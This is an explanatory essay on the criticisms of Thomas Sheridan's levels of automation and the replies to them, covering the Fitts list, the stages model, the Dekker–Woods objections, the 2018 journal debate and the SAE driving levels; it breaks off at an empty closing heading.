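# Criticisms of Thomas B. Sheridan's levels of automation, and the replies

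## What Sheridan's levels of automation say

A level of automation is a rank on a scale that runs from full human control of a task to full machine control. Thomas B. Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew up the best-known scale, which has ten levels, with William Verplank in 1978 for undersea robots. In 2000 Sheridan and two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, made the scale part of a general method for deciding what to automate and how far. Specialists in human factors, the discipline that fits technical systems to the people who operate them, have used the levels ever since, though some have argued that the whole approach is a mistake.

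### The Fitts list

Function allocation, which means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines, was a problem before Sheridan's scale existed. Discussions of it usually begin with a report on air navigation and traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951. Fitts and nine coauthors wanted a general answer to how to divide the work in a future control system, and they wrote eleven short statements. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a long memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, reasoning deductively, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. The list was later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better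 at, machines are better at".

Taken literally, Fitts's list implies that each function should go to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. Fitts's group hedged the list more than its reputation suggests. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and urged great caution in assuming that a person can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. In 1962 Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, judged the list "well out of date" because sensors and computers had overtaken people on many of its items.

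Besides being dated, the rule assigns each function to either the human or the machine, though much real work falls in between. A controller who picks a route from a set prepared by a computer shares the choice with it, and the eleven statements don't cover that arrangement. The 1951 report did outline some intermediate roles elsewhere, such as automatic control under human monitoring. Sheridan and Verplank's scale divides the same middle ground more finely.

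### Ten levels for one decision

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed what was known about controlling underwater vehicles from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls remotely. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous or too costly. Many undersea jobs differed each time, which ruled out fixed automation, and the technology of the day could not produce a robot that worked alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore favoured supervisory control, in which a person plans, gives instructions, monitors and sometimes intervenes, while a computer runs the machine on its own for short periods.

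One example was a manipulator arm that T. L. Brooks was programming in the same MIT laboratory. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and entered a string of commands. The arm gripped the nut, turned half a circle and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, returned and turned again. Once the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator. The operator had chosen the goal and the method, and the computer handled the repetitions.

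How much of such a job should the computer take on? The ten levels lay out the possible answers. In the wording of 2000, which most later authors reproduce, they come to this:

| Level | Who produces the options | Who chooses | The person's power before execution | What the person hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | The person | Complete | No report needed |
| 2 | The computer, which offers a full set | The person | Complete | No report needed |
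| 3 | The computer, which offers a shortlist | The person | Complete | No report needed |
| 4 | The computer, which offers one suggestion | The person, who may ignore it | Complete | No report needed |
| 5 | The computer | The computer, subject to approval | Nothing happens without a yes | Not specified |
| 6 | The computer | The computer, subject to veto | A limited time to say no | Not specified |
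| 7 | The computer | The computer | None | Always a report |
| 8 | The computer | The computer | None | A report on request |
| 9 | The computer | The computer | None | A report if the computer selects one |
| 10 | The computer | The computer | None | Nothing; the computer ignores the person |

The difference between one level and the next changes along the scale. From level 1 to level 4, the computer does more and more to find options, but the person still makes the choice. From level 7 upward, the person has no part in the choice, and the levels differ only in what the computer reports.

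If the operator does nothing, the computer's action is stopped at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, illustrate the difference with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In its automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, and crews usually left the system in that mode. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues report that problems in the automatic mode were the suspected cause, and consider 15 seconds too short for an operator both to sort out false radar targets and to establish whether an aircraft is friendly.

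The familiar table is a condensed version of a longer one. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes the original, which filled three pages and set human functions beside computer functions, with arrows showing which steps depended on which. It divided a decision into requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Its title restricted the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". On this reading, level 10 means full automation of one step, not of a whole aircraft or control room. Johnson and colleagues suggest that later researchers applied the scale far beyond this scope, which might explain Sheridan's remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

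The wording has also changed between versions. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest level of the 1978 version as one where the person does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. At the lowest level of the 2000 version, the computer gives no help. Sheridan published a nine-level scale in 2014 that omits the level at which the computer determines whether to inform anyone. At its third level, the computer prioritizes the options instead of narrowing them down. A reference to "level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the author names the version.

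### Four stages, each with its own level

Some automation doesn't choose actions, such as a radar that finds aircraft or a display that projects their paths. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The stages follow a simplified account of how people process information. Each has its own level, so a system has a profile of four settings. The ten ranks fit the decision stage unchanged, and the other stages can use modified scales with more or fewer ranks.

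Later researchers often reduce the profile to a degree of automation, a single ordering in which a higher level or a later stage counts as more automation. By that measure, a computer that recommends a turn is more automated than one that only predicts a collision. The abstract of Sheridan and Verplank's report contains the phrase "degree of automation", but the combined ordering depends on the stages, which were added 22 years later.

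The 2000 model also includes a procedure for designers. They decide which of the four stages of a function to automate and propose a level for each. They then assess, under four headings, how the proposal would affect the people who have to work with it.

Mental workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in the system and what will happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the important cues, understanding them and predicting what will follow. Complacency, in this literature, means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Loss of skill sets in when people seldom perform a task by hand. Together these effects can leave an operator "out of the loop", which means the operator has lost track of an automated process and is slow to step in when it fails.

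A higher level of automation may relieve one problem and worsen another. Cummings and colleagues associate too much automation with decayed skills, poor awareness and slow diagnosis of failures, and too little with overload, inconsistency and boredom. They describe two displays for matching missiles to missions, only one level apart. The level 2 display gave military users detailed, lightly filtered information, and they generally found the workload excessive. The level 3 display presented the problem graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the solutions, but users complained that they could not see enough detail to understand the problem fully. These results were preliminary.

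If a proposal passes the human-performance check, the designers then check how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of an error would be. If the results of either check are poor, they go back and choose a different stage or level. They may end up with a range of acceptable levels instead of a single one.

### A conflict warning for air traffic controllers

Suppose designers want an aid that warns a controller when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. At the acquisition stage, radar and aircraft transmitters supply positions, heights and speeds. With little automation, the controller picks the relevant aircraft out of the display, while with more, the computer filters the traffic and highlights some of it. At the analysis stage, the computer projects each path a few minutes ahead and compares the aircraft in pairs. Automating this comparison is useful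 partly because twenty aircraft make 190 pairs.

The decision stage begins once the computer has found a conflict. The computer could then list every workable turn, climb or change of speed (level 2), recommend one of them (level 4), or select one and give the controller a few seconds to object (level 6). At the last stage, the controller can radio the instruction to the pilot, or the computer can transmit it to the cockpit.

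If the first proposal automates all four stages heavily, with the decision at level 6, workload in normal traffic should fall. Awareness may fall too, because a controller who waits for an alert has less reason to keep track of all the traffic. Sheridan worried about this in a similar shift in controllers' work, and asked whether they would have time to drop an unrelated task, look at the situation, understand it, decide and contact the aircraft. A complacent controller might also stop examining pairs of aircraft that the computer has not flagged, and would get little practice at solving conflicts unaided.

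Even a reliable aid can give mostly false alerts, because real conflicts are rare. Suppose that one pair of aircraft in a thousand is in conflict, and that the aid catches 99 per cent of conflicts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of safe pairs. In 100,000 pairs, it will flag 99 of the 100 real conflicts and 999 of the 99,900 safe pairs, so about nine alerts in ten will be false. At level 4, a false alert briefly distracts and annoys the controller. At level 6, it may turn an aircraft that was in no danger, possibly towards another one.

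So the designers repeat the process, and this time they might keep the acquisition and analysis stages highly automated, lower the decision stage to level 4 and leave the radio call to the controller. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reached a similar view of air traffic control in 2000. They accepted high levels of automation for acquisition and analysis if the equipment proved reliable, but where the risk was high they wanted the computer to do no more than suggest a preferred action.

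### Describing, prescribing and predicting

Readers can take this framework to make three different claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that levels and stages describe systems by giving people a shared way to record who does what. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) uses them this way to sort data-analysis tools in which person and computer both take the initiative, and finds only five of the ten levels in use. It also notes that the second version of Voyager, a charting tool, moved down the scale and gave users back some control over the charts. The scale makes that change easy to state, but describing the change doesn't settle whether it was wise, or answer the charge by the researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods that automation alters the work it takes over.

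Another claim is that designers can use the framework to choose a design. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, defends the weaker claim that the scale mainly concerns who has the authority to make the final decision. On this account, nobody meant the scale as a rigid design criterion, and it was valuable because it showed engineers the possibilities and gave them a language for comparing them. That is a fair defence of the ten levels alone, but the 2000 procedure is supposed to end in a recommendation, and it contains no rule for how much loss of awareness a given reduction in workload justifies. Designers have to judge that themselves. The levels of driving automation published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, raise a similar question about how far a classification can guide the people who build the product.

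The boldest claim is that the framework can predict how well operators will perform from the degree of automation. The procedure relies on some version of this claim, because checking human performance in a system that does not yet exist means forecasting it. The best-known general forecast is the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves performance in routine conditions but harms it more when the automation fails. Confirming this effect requires measuring how people perform when working with automation, including when it fails.

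## The objection that automation changes the work it takes over

Forecasting how people will perform with an automated system requires knowing what they will be doing. Dekker and Woods (2002) argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that the usual methods of dividing work between people and machines get this wrong. The methods they criticized included the Fitts list and the model that Sheridan published with Parasuraman and Wickens in 2000. They did not think that refining such methods would help.

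### The case against asking "who does what"

Substitution is the assumption that a machine can take over a human task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Woods and two colleagues called it a myth in 1997. A designer who gives each function to whichever performs it better, person or machine, relies on this assumption. The designer compares them on the work as it was before the machine arrived, so the comparison is out of date if the machine changes that work.

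Dekker and Woods hold that machines change the work they take over. People adapt their skills and routines to the new equipment, and a list of who does what can't capture that change. They reject the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses", in a passage quoted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). Dekker later added that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than cancelling a human weakness.

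A longer list or a finer scale would therefore repeat the mistake in more detail. So Dekker and Woods wanted developers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how people and machines can work together.

*Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the change with a five-year-old who helps with the dishes. When the child takes over the washing, the adult has to watch the child, which may take as much effort as washing up. A table of who does what would show only that the washing has passed from the adult to the child. If the child washes each plate unless the adult objects, the arrangement is at level 6 on Sheridan's scale. The level records the adult's right to object, but not that the adult has to stand at the sink the whole time to use it.

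*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams who had received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams needed a display that the system did not offer by default. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window to the screen. The staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time. A designer comparing how well people and machines read blood pressure would be unlikely to have counted this setup work among the tasks.

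The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are a more ambiguous example. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, partly so that the new model would handle like earlier 737s, and insisted that pilots moving to it needed no extra training. But the software changed the pilots' job, because they now had to recognise when it was moving the tail and stop it. Before the first crash, they did not know it existed. Hollnagel and Dekker connect the accidents with the missing training. However, the software also acted on the reading of a single sensor, and an engineer could have condemned that design without any theory of how automation changes work.

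### The work left over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of the problem in a 1983 essay on the "ironies of automation". As Hollnagel and Dekker retell it, designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often with little support. The designers also ask the operator to monitor a machine installed because it does the job better than the operator can.

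Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses the name "leftover allocation" for automating everything that technology allows and giving people the rest. Sheridan's scale does not recommend this policy but makes it easy to follow, because the familiar table defines each level mainly by what the computer does. A designer can choose a level without asking whether the remaining tasks add up to a job that one person can do. An autopilot, for instance, reduces a crew's average workload, but when a controller orders a new route, the crew may have to reprogram it in a hurry while talking on the radio and looking for charts. The objection applies less to the longer table of 1978, which set human functions beside the computer's.

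A system's level can also be a poor guide to how much choice a person has. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. Inagaki puts it at level 4, since the pilots may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. But they are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds. A Patriot missile battery in automatic mode is nominally two levels higher, yet its crew had about three times as long to reject the computer's decision.

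### The reply of 2008

In 2004, before Sheridan and his coauthors answered, Dekker and Erik Hollnagel widened the dispute by attacking situation awareness and similar concepts as "folk models", everyday notions that have no scientific standing because no evidence could count against them. This was relevant to the levels of automation because designers following the 2000 procedure judge a proposed design largely by its effects on workload and awareness. If those terms have no definite meaning, designers cannot check these effects.

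Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the critics had caricatured their framework as "abracadabra" and made several factual and conceptual errors in describing it. Much of their article defends the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiological signals and subjective ratings, and can supplement these measurements with computer models. They also cited a large body of experiments and maintained that the concepts are distinct from performance.

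Air traffic control illustrates that distinction. A controller might keep every aircraft safely separated for an hour despite having lost track of half of them. Researchers could stop the exercise, blank the screen and ask where the aircraft are and where they are heading. This test makes the prediction that controllers will answer worse at level 6 than at level 4 falsifiable.

Parasuraman and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. It doesn't settle the earlier objection about substitution, though, because a designer may measure workload well without having foreseen the tasks that produce it.

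Sheridan and his co-authors give their best answer to this objection in the abstract of their 2000 paper, where they write that automation changes human activity rather than merely supplanting it, and can impose new coordination demands on the operator. They cannot fairly be accused of believing that automation simply replaces human work. The objection has more force against their procedure, because none of its steps has designers list the new tasks that their proposal would create.

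The conflict warning for air traffic controllers would create several new tasks, such as judging whether an alert is false and working out why the computer prefers one turn to another, perhaps while a second alert is waiting. Designers will probably discover these tasks in time to change the level if they try a prototype with working controllers, but probably not if they forecast the effects from the stage and level alone. The objection therefore identifies a gap in the procedure that a careful team could fill, but it does not show that choosing levels is futile.

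### Sheridan's doubts about function allocation

Sheridan had his own reservations about function allocation, some of them nearly as strong as the critics'. At the 1997 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he organised and chaired a debate on the motion that nobody could ever allocate functions between humans and machines on a rational basis. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) reports that Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for the motion, while Woods and Peter Hancock spoke against it. Woods was therefore defending the possibility of rational allocation five years before he and Dekker told developers to abandon the question of who does what. However, he may not have chosen his side in the debate, and a rational allocation need not rest on a list of human and machine strengths.

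Sheridan's writings show his view more clearly than his chairing of a debate does. In "Function allocation: algorithm, alchemy or apostasy?", published in the same year as the model with Parasuraman and Wickens, he complained that many human factors engineers had treated the Fitts list as gospel. De Winter and Dodou quote him as saying that Fitts and his colleagues never meant the list to be the equivalent of Moses's commandments or Luther's theses.

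In 2002 he went further and said, in a passage Inagaki quotes, that designers who want to use the list need context-specific data, and that "these data are mostly unavailable". For example, to decide whether a controller or a computer is better at spotting conflicts, they would need error rates for the particular display and traffic, perhaps at the end of a long shift. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex control systems, note that Fitts's group had already seen the need for a research programme to collect such figures. More than three decades later, in 1985, Harold Price found that methods of function allocation still assumed the data would exist.

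Sheridan concluded, following an argument the researcher Jordan made in 1963, that engineers should discard the comparison between human and machine. He wanted to keep the facts about what each does best, because they show how the two complement each other. Sheridan had therefore also given up the comparison in the year that Dekker and Woods attacked it, but he differed from them in what he kept, including the levels.

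In a 2014 article for pilots and controllers, Sheridan writes that the debate over whether operators should stay in the loop is really about which level of automation to use. But he also discusses the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. A pilot who wanted to descend faster selected an autopilot mode that instead made the aircraft start to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the automatic throttle into a mode where it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three people watching the instruments noticed the switch, and the aircraft hit the seawall short of the runway. Pilots have to keep track of such modes only because of the automation, and Sheridan asks whether some systems have become too complex for busy operators to understand. His scale doesn't measure that difficulty, since a system can have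 two modes or twenty at the same level.

Other researchers tried to preserve function allocation by letting it change over time. Pilots usually steer and control altitude themselves at take-off, let the automation control altitude during the climb, hand over both tasks in the cruise and take one back before landing. Inagaki therefore proposes asking "who does what and when". In adaptive automation, the system reassigns a function when conditions or the operator's workload call for it. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) presents this line of work as researchers' strong endorsement of rational assignment. This approach addresses the complaint that a fixed allocation ignores fatigue and time pressure, but it doesn't remove the problem of substitution, because people have to notice each handover and adjust to it, which is additional work.

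### A defence of the list

Sheridan was willing to drop the comparison, but de Winter and Dodou defend it by treating the Fitts list as a scientific theory about which functions end up automated. They say the list is meant to explain decisions already made, not to guide engineers. They think it does well on six criteria for theories, including simplicity and generality. They observe that in aviation, robotics and driving, machines have mostly received the routine work while people kept diagnosis and planning, as the list would predict.

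They also deny that the list reduces people to machines. Its human half consists of abilities such as improvisation and judgment, which nobody in 1951 could describe mechanically, and the report's foreword warned against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour. Hollnagel and Dekker see the opposite attitude in the same report's remark about "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". In their view, the discipline has treated people as unreliable components ever since, although systems work only because people vary what they do to fill gaps in the design.

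This defence does not fully answer Dekker and Woods, because a rule may correctly predict which tasks companies will automate without predicting what work their staff will do afterwards. The prediction also holds less well than it did in 2011, when de Winter and Dodou could point out that it was still people's job to perceive patterns, reason inductively and improvise. AI has since taken over a good deal of such work.

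Their counterargument is stronger. They argue that theories stressing cooperation between people and machines offer no explicit way to decide whether to automate a given function, and that researchers can't easily test one such theory against another. They cite Sheridan's 2004 remark that nobody had yet worked out what human-machine cooperation means in useful terms. Engineers who have to build a system soon could reasonably ask the critics what to do instead.

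### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues give the most developed answer. Johnson and colleagues object that function allocation, supervisory control and their successors all use levels of autonomy as the benchmark for the machine and the basis for dividing tasks. Bradshaw and colleagues call this a common flaw, because it leads designers to assign tasks according to what a machine can do alone, usually without regard to context. They reprint Robert Hoffman's "un-Fitts list", which summarises Woods's findings about what people and machines need from each other. For example, machines have little sensitivity to context, so people must keep them aligned with it, while people build machines to help them stay informed about events.

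Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich turned the idea into a method called interdependence analysis. The designer divides an activity into steps and notes the abilities that each step requires. For every step, the designer then considers different pairings, with one party performing the step and the other supporting it. The performer may be able to do it alone, do it alone but not with full reliability, contribute but need help, or not do it at all. The supporter's help may be necessary, may make the work more reliable or more efficient, or may be impossible. For the conflict warning, one row might look like this:

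| Step | Abilities required | Computer performs, controller supports | Controller performs, computer supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether two aircraft will really pass too close | Projecting both paths; knowing what the pilots have agreed to do | The computer can do it, but not with full reliability, because it has not heard a pilot agree by radio to level off early. The controller can make the result more reliable. | The controller can do it, but not with full reliability in heavy traffic. The computer can make the result more reliable by checking every pair. |

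The ratings lead to design requirements. The controller has to see which paths the computer is assuming, which the method calls observability. The controller also has to know how far ahead the computer looks and when it will raise an alert (predictability), and be able to tell it that one aircraft will level off, so that the computer can recalculate (directability). On Sheridan's scale, an aid that recommends a single turn is at level 4 whether or not it has any of these features.

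This improves on a level alone and gives the engineer something to build. But it departs less from function allocation than the critics imply. The designer still divides the work into steps and rates what people and machines can do, so the method needs a coarser form of some of the knowledge that Sheridan found missing. The ratings also don't determine which pairing to choose. A designer who fills in the table at a desk could overlook a task like the anaesthetic team's preparations as easily as one who uses the ten levels.

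Experiments could show whether designs made this way work better, and a little evidence already supports the idea behind them. Bradshaw and colleagues report on a study in which students and a computer partner played a version of Blocks World, a simple block-moving game. Giving the partner more autonomy did not always improve the team's performance. Sometimes it made the partner harder to follow, and coordination broke down more often. A student game is very different from air traffic control, but the study did test the idea, since it could have found that more autonomy always helped.

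The broader claim that automation transforms work is harder to test. In 2024, researchers who run experiments with operators in nuclear control-room simulators complained that Dekker and Woods's writings were a delight to read but left them doubting whether the ideas could be tested experimentally. Twenty years earlier, Dekker and Hollnagel had made much the same criticism of situation awareness. The claim's proponents could answer this criticism by predicting, before a particular system goes into service, which new tasks it will create, and then checking whether those tasks appear.

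## Whether levels help designers: the 2018 debate

In March 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on how researchers should model people's work with automation. David Kaber, an industrial engineer then at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead article, about the assumptions people make when they sort automation into levels. He had a stake in the debate because he and Endsley had published their own scale in 1999. Sheridan, Wickens, Endsley and other specialists wrote replies.

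### Kaber's case for finer levels

Most models of levels and stages start from an account of how one person processes information. Kaber doubted that such an account describes what operators do with a complex system, and he thought that teamwork and trust probably matter too. He was also troubled that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results. Designers can't use such results to predict how a higher level will affect operators. Kaber wrote that if nobody can connect the theoretical descriptions to observed performance, they "have little import in terms of systems design", a statement his critics later used against him.

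His article also lists conceptual criticisms, and the engineering news site EE World Online reproduces some of them. The criticisms include that some levels should not be used at all, that levels do not address the right design question, and that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. At level 6 of Sheridan's scale, for example, an air traffic controller might have a few seconds to veto a turn. If the turn is bad and the controller fails to veto it, the level shows that the controller could have stopped it, but not whether anyone should blame the controller.

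Kaber still wanted to keep the levels. He found them handy, believed that human factors researchers had nothing better to give designers, and pointed to the levels of driving automation as a sign that engineers find such scales useful. He proposed adding to each level a description of how it affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness, in normal operation and when something goes wrong. Designers could then see the drawbacks of choosing a level, which its rank alone does not show. But somebody would have to collect the data for every level, and in 2002 Sheridan had called such data mostly unavailable.

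### Sheridan's answer

Sheridan did not defend the levels as a design method. He wrote that "making a science out of human-automation function allocation" might be unachievable, and he expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes him as saying that he had never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation" and that some later scales were "not appropriate" to their context. His main example was the categories that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses for automated vehicles.

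Much of this agrees with what Sheridan had said for twenty years. He had chaired the debate on whether function allocation could ever be rational, and had complained that engineers accepted the Fitts list without question. In his 2000 article he compared the designer to a bridge builder, who starts with intuition and only later uses objective tools. The 1978 report is also consistent with this, because it listed ten ways to divide a single decision without saying which to choose.

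The model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 is harder to reconcile with the disclaimer, because it is a prescription in the ordinary sense of the word, if a loose one. In their abstract, they offer "an objective basis" for choosing what to automate and how far. They then give designers a sequence of steps that ends in an acceptable level or range of levels.

A defender could reply that the procedure is iterative and leaves the hardest trade-offs to the designers' judgment. However, checking a proposal on paper means forecasting how people will perform, while trial and error means building something and observing how they do. If the forecast rests mostly on experience and art, its basis is not very objective. Sheridan's disclaimer is therefore accurate about the ten levels of 1978, but it amounts to a retreat from the joint claim of 2000. The word "objective" may have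 been more his coauthors' than his, and one of them, Wickens, did not retreat from the claim.

### Refine, widen or discard

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that both simplifying and elaborating the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Ranking designs by degree of automation alone would simplify it, leaving the designer one trade-off to weigh, the lumberjack effect. The model also needs elaborating because people's responses do not change smoothly as the degree rises. In the conflict warning for controllers, for instance, moving from level 2 to level 4 might make little difference, while moving from level 4 to level 6 might make a large one. Wickens's proposal is the most useful one for a designer if the trade-off holds for trained professionals, but otherwise it is of little use.

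Endsley also kept the levels, but as one design choice among several. Her broader model adds the design of the interface and how people and automation interact. She describes an "automation conundrum" in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Designers can respond by lowering the level, or by keeping it and improving the display, for example by showing a controller the projected paths behind a recommended turn.

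Christopher Miller argued that dividing a complicated problem into discrete levels can isolate some causes of good or bad performance, but leaves out details that the designer needs. He wanted more attention to how people and machines negotiate who does which task, and to the shared understanding of the work that this negotiation requires. John Lee took up Dekker and Woods's contrast between "who does what" and "how to work together". He wrote that assigning functions to a machine creates "new functions for the people who are left to manage the automation", and proposed mapping the whole network of people and machines in which the automation operates. An automated car, for example, competes with other vehicles for space in a lane, and the car's level of automation gives no information about those vehicles.

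In 2014 Cummings had valued the scale as a language for comparing designs, but now she saw no use for it in design beyond classifying systems. She preferred to ask what kind of reasoning a task demands. Keeping a car in its lane takes skill, and stopping at a red light means following a rule. But when a police officer waves a driver through the red light, the driver has to reason from knowledge of the situation. Cummings wrote that until cars could handle this last kind of task under uncertainty at least as well as people, they would be "only partially capable, but potentially very dangerous".

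The most hostile reply came from Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They borrowed Jordan's 1963 argument about function allocation, that when a field is stuck despite hard work, the likely cause is faulty concepts and not a shortage of facts. Kaber had suggested that the modelling of levels was still in its infancy, and they answered that this was "a 65-year old infancy". They also followed the sociologist Charles Perrow in holding that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. If the behaviour of a complex system emerges from unpredictable interactions, a finer scale will not make it predictable. They wanted researchers to build prototypes, test them in realistic settings and draw design principles from the results, which in practice is close to Sheridan's trial and error.

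Jamieson and Skraaning's own work on highly automated nuclear plants had raised questions that they could not answer from research on levels. These included whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one operator should handle the exchange or the whole crew should hear it. Two plants could differ on both points and have the same level of automation. This is good evidence that the levels are incomplete, but not that they are faulty. That charge depends on the failed predictions, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves stress how few experiments have used professionals in complex settings. With so little evidence, it is rash to recommend the levels for a nuclear plant, but it is also hard to show that they have failed there.

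They were right that the lack of a replacement does not make a bad theory good. But they also warned against settling on any single alternative, including teamwork and trust, and engineers still have to use something.

Kaber (2019) later responded with *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, which gave nearly everyone's proposal a place in the life of a system. At the concept phase, designers would use an ordinary scale of levels to list feasible divisions of work and predict their results. In detailed design, they would use Kaber's more descriptive levels, Lee's networks, and co-active design, Johnson and colleagues' method for planning coordinated work. They would then refine the design with prototypes, using interdependence analysis to check that people and machines work as a team. Once the system was in service, they would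 watch how operators adapted and feed the data back into the models.

This makes the levels a first sketch, a considerable concession from Kaber, who had hoped to turn them into detailed guidance. The plan is also demanding, with five methods for the concept phase alone, and he offered no test of whether teams that follow it build better systems. His review covers nine of the contributions to the debate. It omits those by Sheridan and by Jamieson and Skraaning, neither of which proposed a new method for the timeline.

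### Airlines, drilling rigs and a naval vessel

Several airlines had tried to work with levels before the debate began. A working group reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2013 that these airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels, arranged as a simple hierarchy, for using the systems that control an aircraft's path. After some experience, several of them concluded that they had assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", as Jamieson and Skraaning quote the report. They rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

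A pilot can let the autopilot steer while setting the thrust by hand, or steer by hand while the automatic throttle holds the speed. Neither arrangement is obviously the higher level of automation. This is a strong objection to giving a whole cockpit one number, but a weaker objection to Sheridan's scale, which originally applied to a single step of a decision. The airlines were also writing rules for pilots, not designing aircraft.

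William Kaliardos, who works at the FAA, offers evidence on design in *Enough Fluff* (2022). When the agency approves a new aircraft, he explains, technical specialists examine potentially hundreds of functions, how the manufacturer has implemented each one, and how they interact. They do not use categories of automation, because the categories hide the details they have to check. He accepts that such categories can help structure research or describe a general trend.

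At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, said that a technical group on drilling automation had spent five or six meetings reviewing two scales, one by Sheridan and Verplank and one by Endsley and Kaber. He asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was there, checked that he had understood, and Chapman replied that the group considered the levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This is one exchange, retold by an opponent of levels, and it is unclear which design decisions the engineers had hoped to make with them. However, the group had spent more time on the idea than most design teams would.

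*Designing by Degree* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a naval project. It combines levels with diagrams of how people and machines share a task, and applies them to an uncrewed surface vessel. Experts in the field compared three patterns, in which the crew delegates tasks throughout, delegates goals throughout, or works with a level that varies across the stages of a decision. They judged that the third pattern best matched operational needs, regulations and the available technology. This supports the separate settings for each stage that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens introduced in 2000, but it is expert opinion about proposed designs, not a measurement of how crews perform with them.

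### The levels of driving automation

SAE International's scale for road vehicles is far better known to the public than Sheridan's. It has six levels, which in the edition of 2016 come to this:

| Level | What the car does while the feature is on | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained control of steering or speed | All the driving |
| 1 | Steering or speed | The rest, including watching the road |
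| 2 | Steering and speed | Watches the road, supervises and intervenes |
| 3 | All the driving, under certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | All the driving under certain conditions, including the response to a failure | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

Sheridan's scale ranks ways of sharing one decision, whereas the six driving levels combine several questions: which parts of the driving the car performs, who watches the road, and who acts when something fails. Kaliardos counts three driving functions (speed, steering and responding to objects). Each can occur in normal or fallback operation, with or without an assessment of the surroundings, and as a decision or an action. That makes 24 possibilities, even before anyone combines them or divides them between person and machine, so six levels can cover only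 some of them.

Jamieson and Skraaning note that the selection also leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, though both intervene in speed or steering. Technology and Society points out that the standard does not specify the limits within which a Level 4 car must operate, so one might be confined to a few mapped streets while another might drive anywhere in good weather.

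### Level 3 and the driver who does not respond

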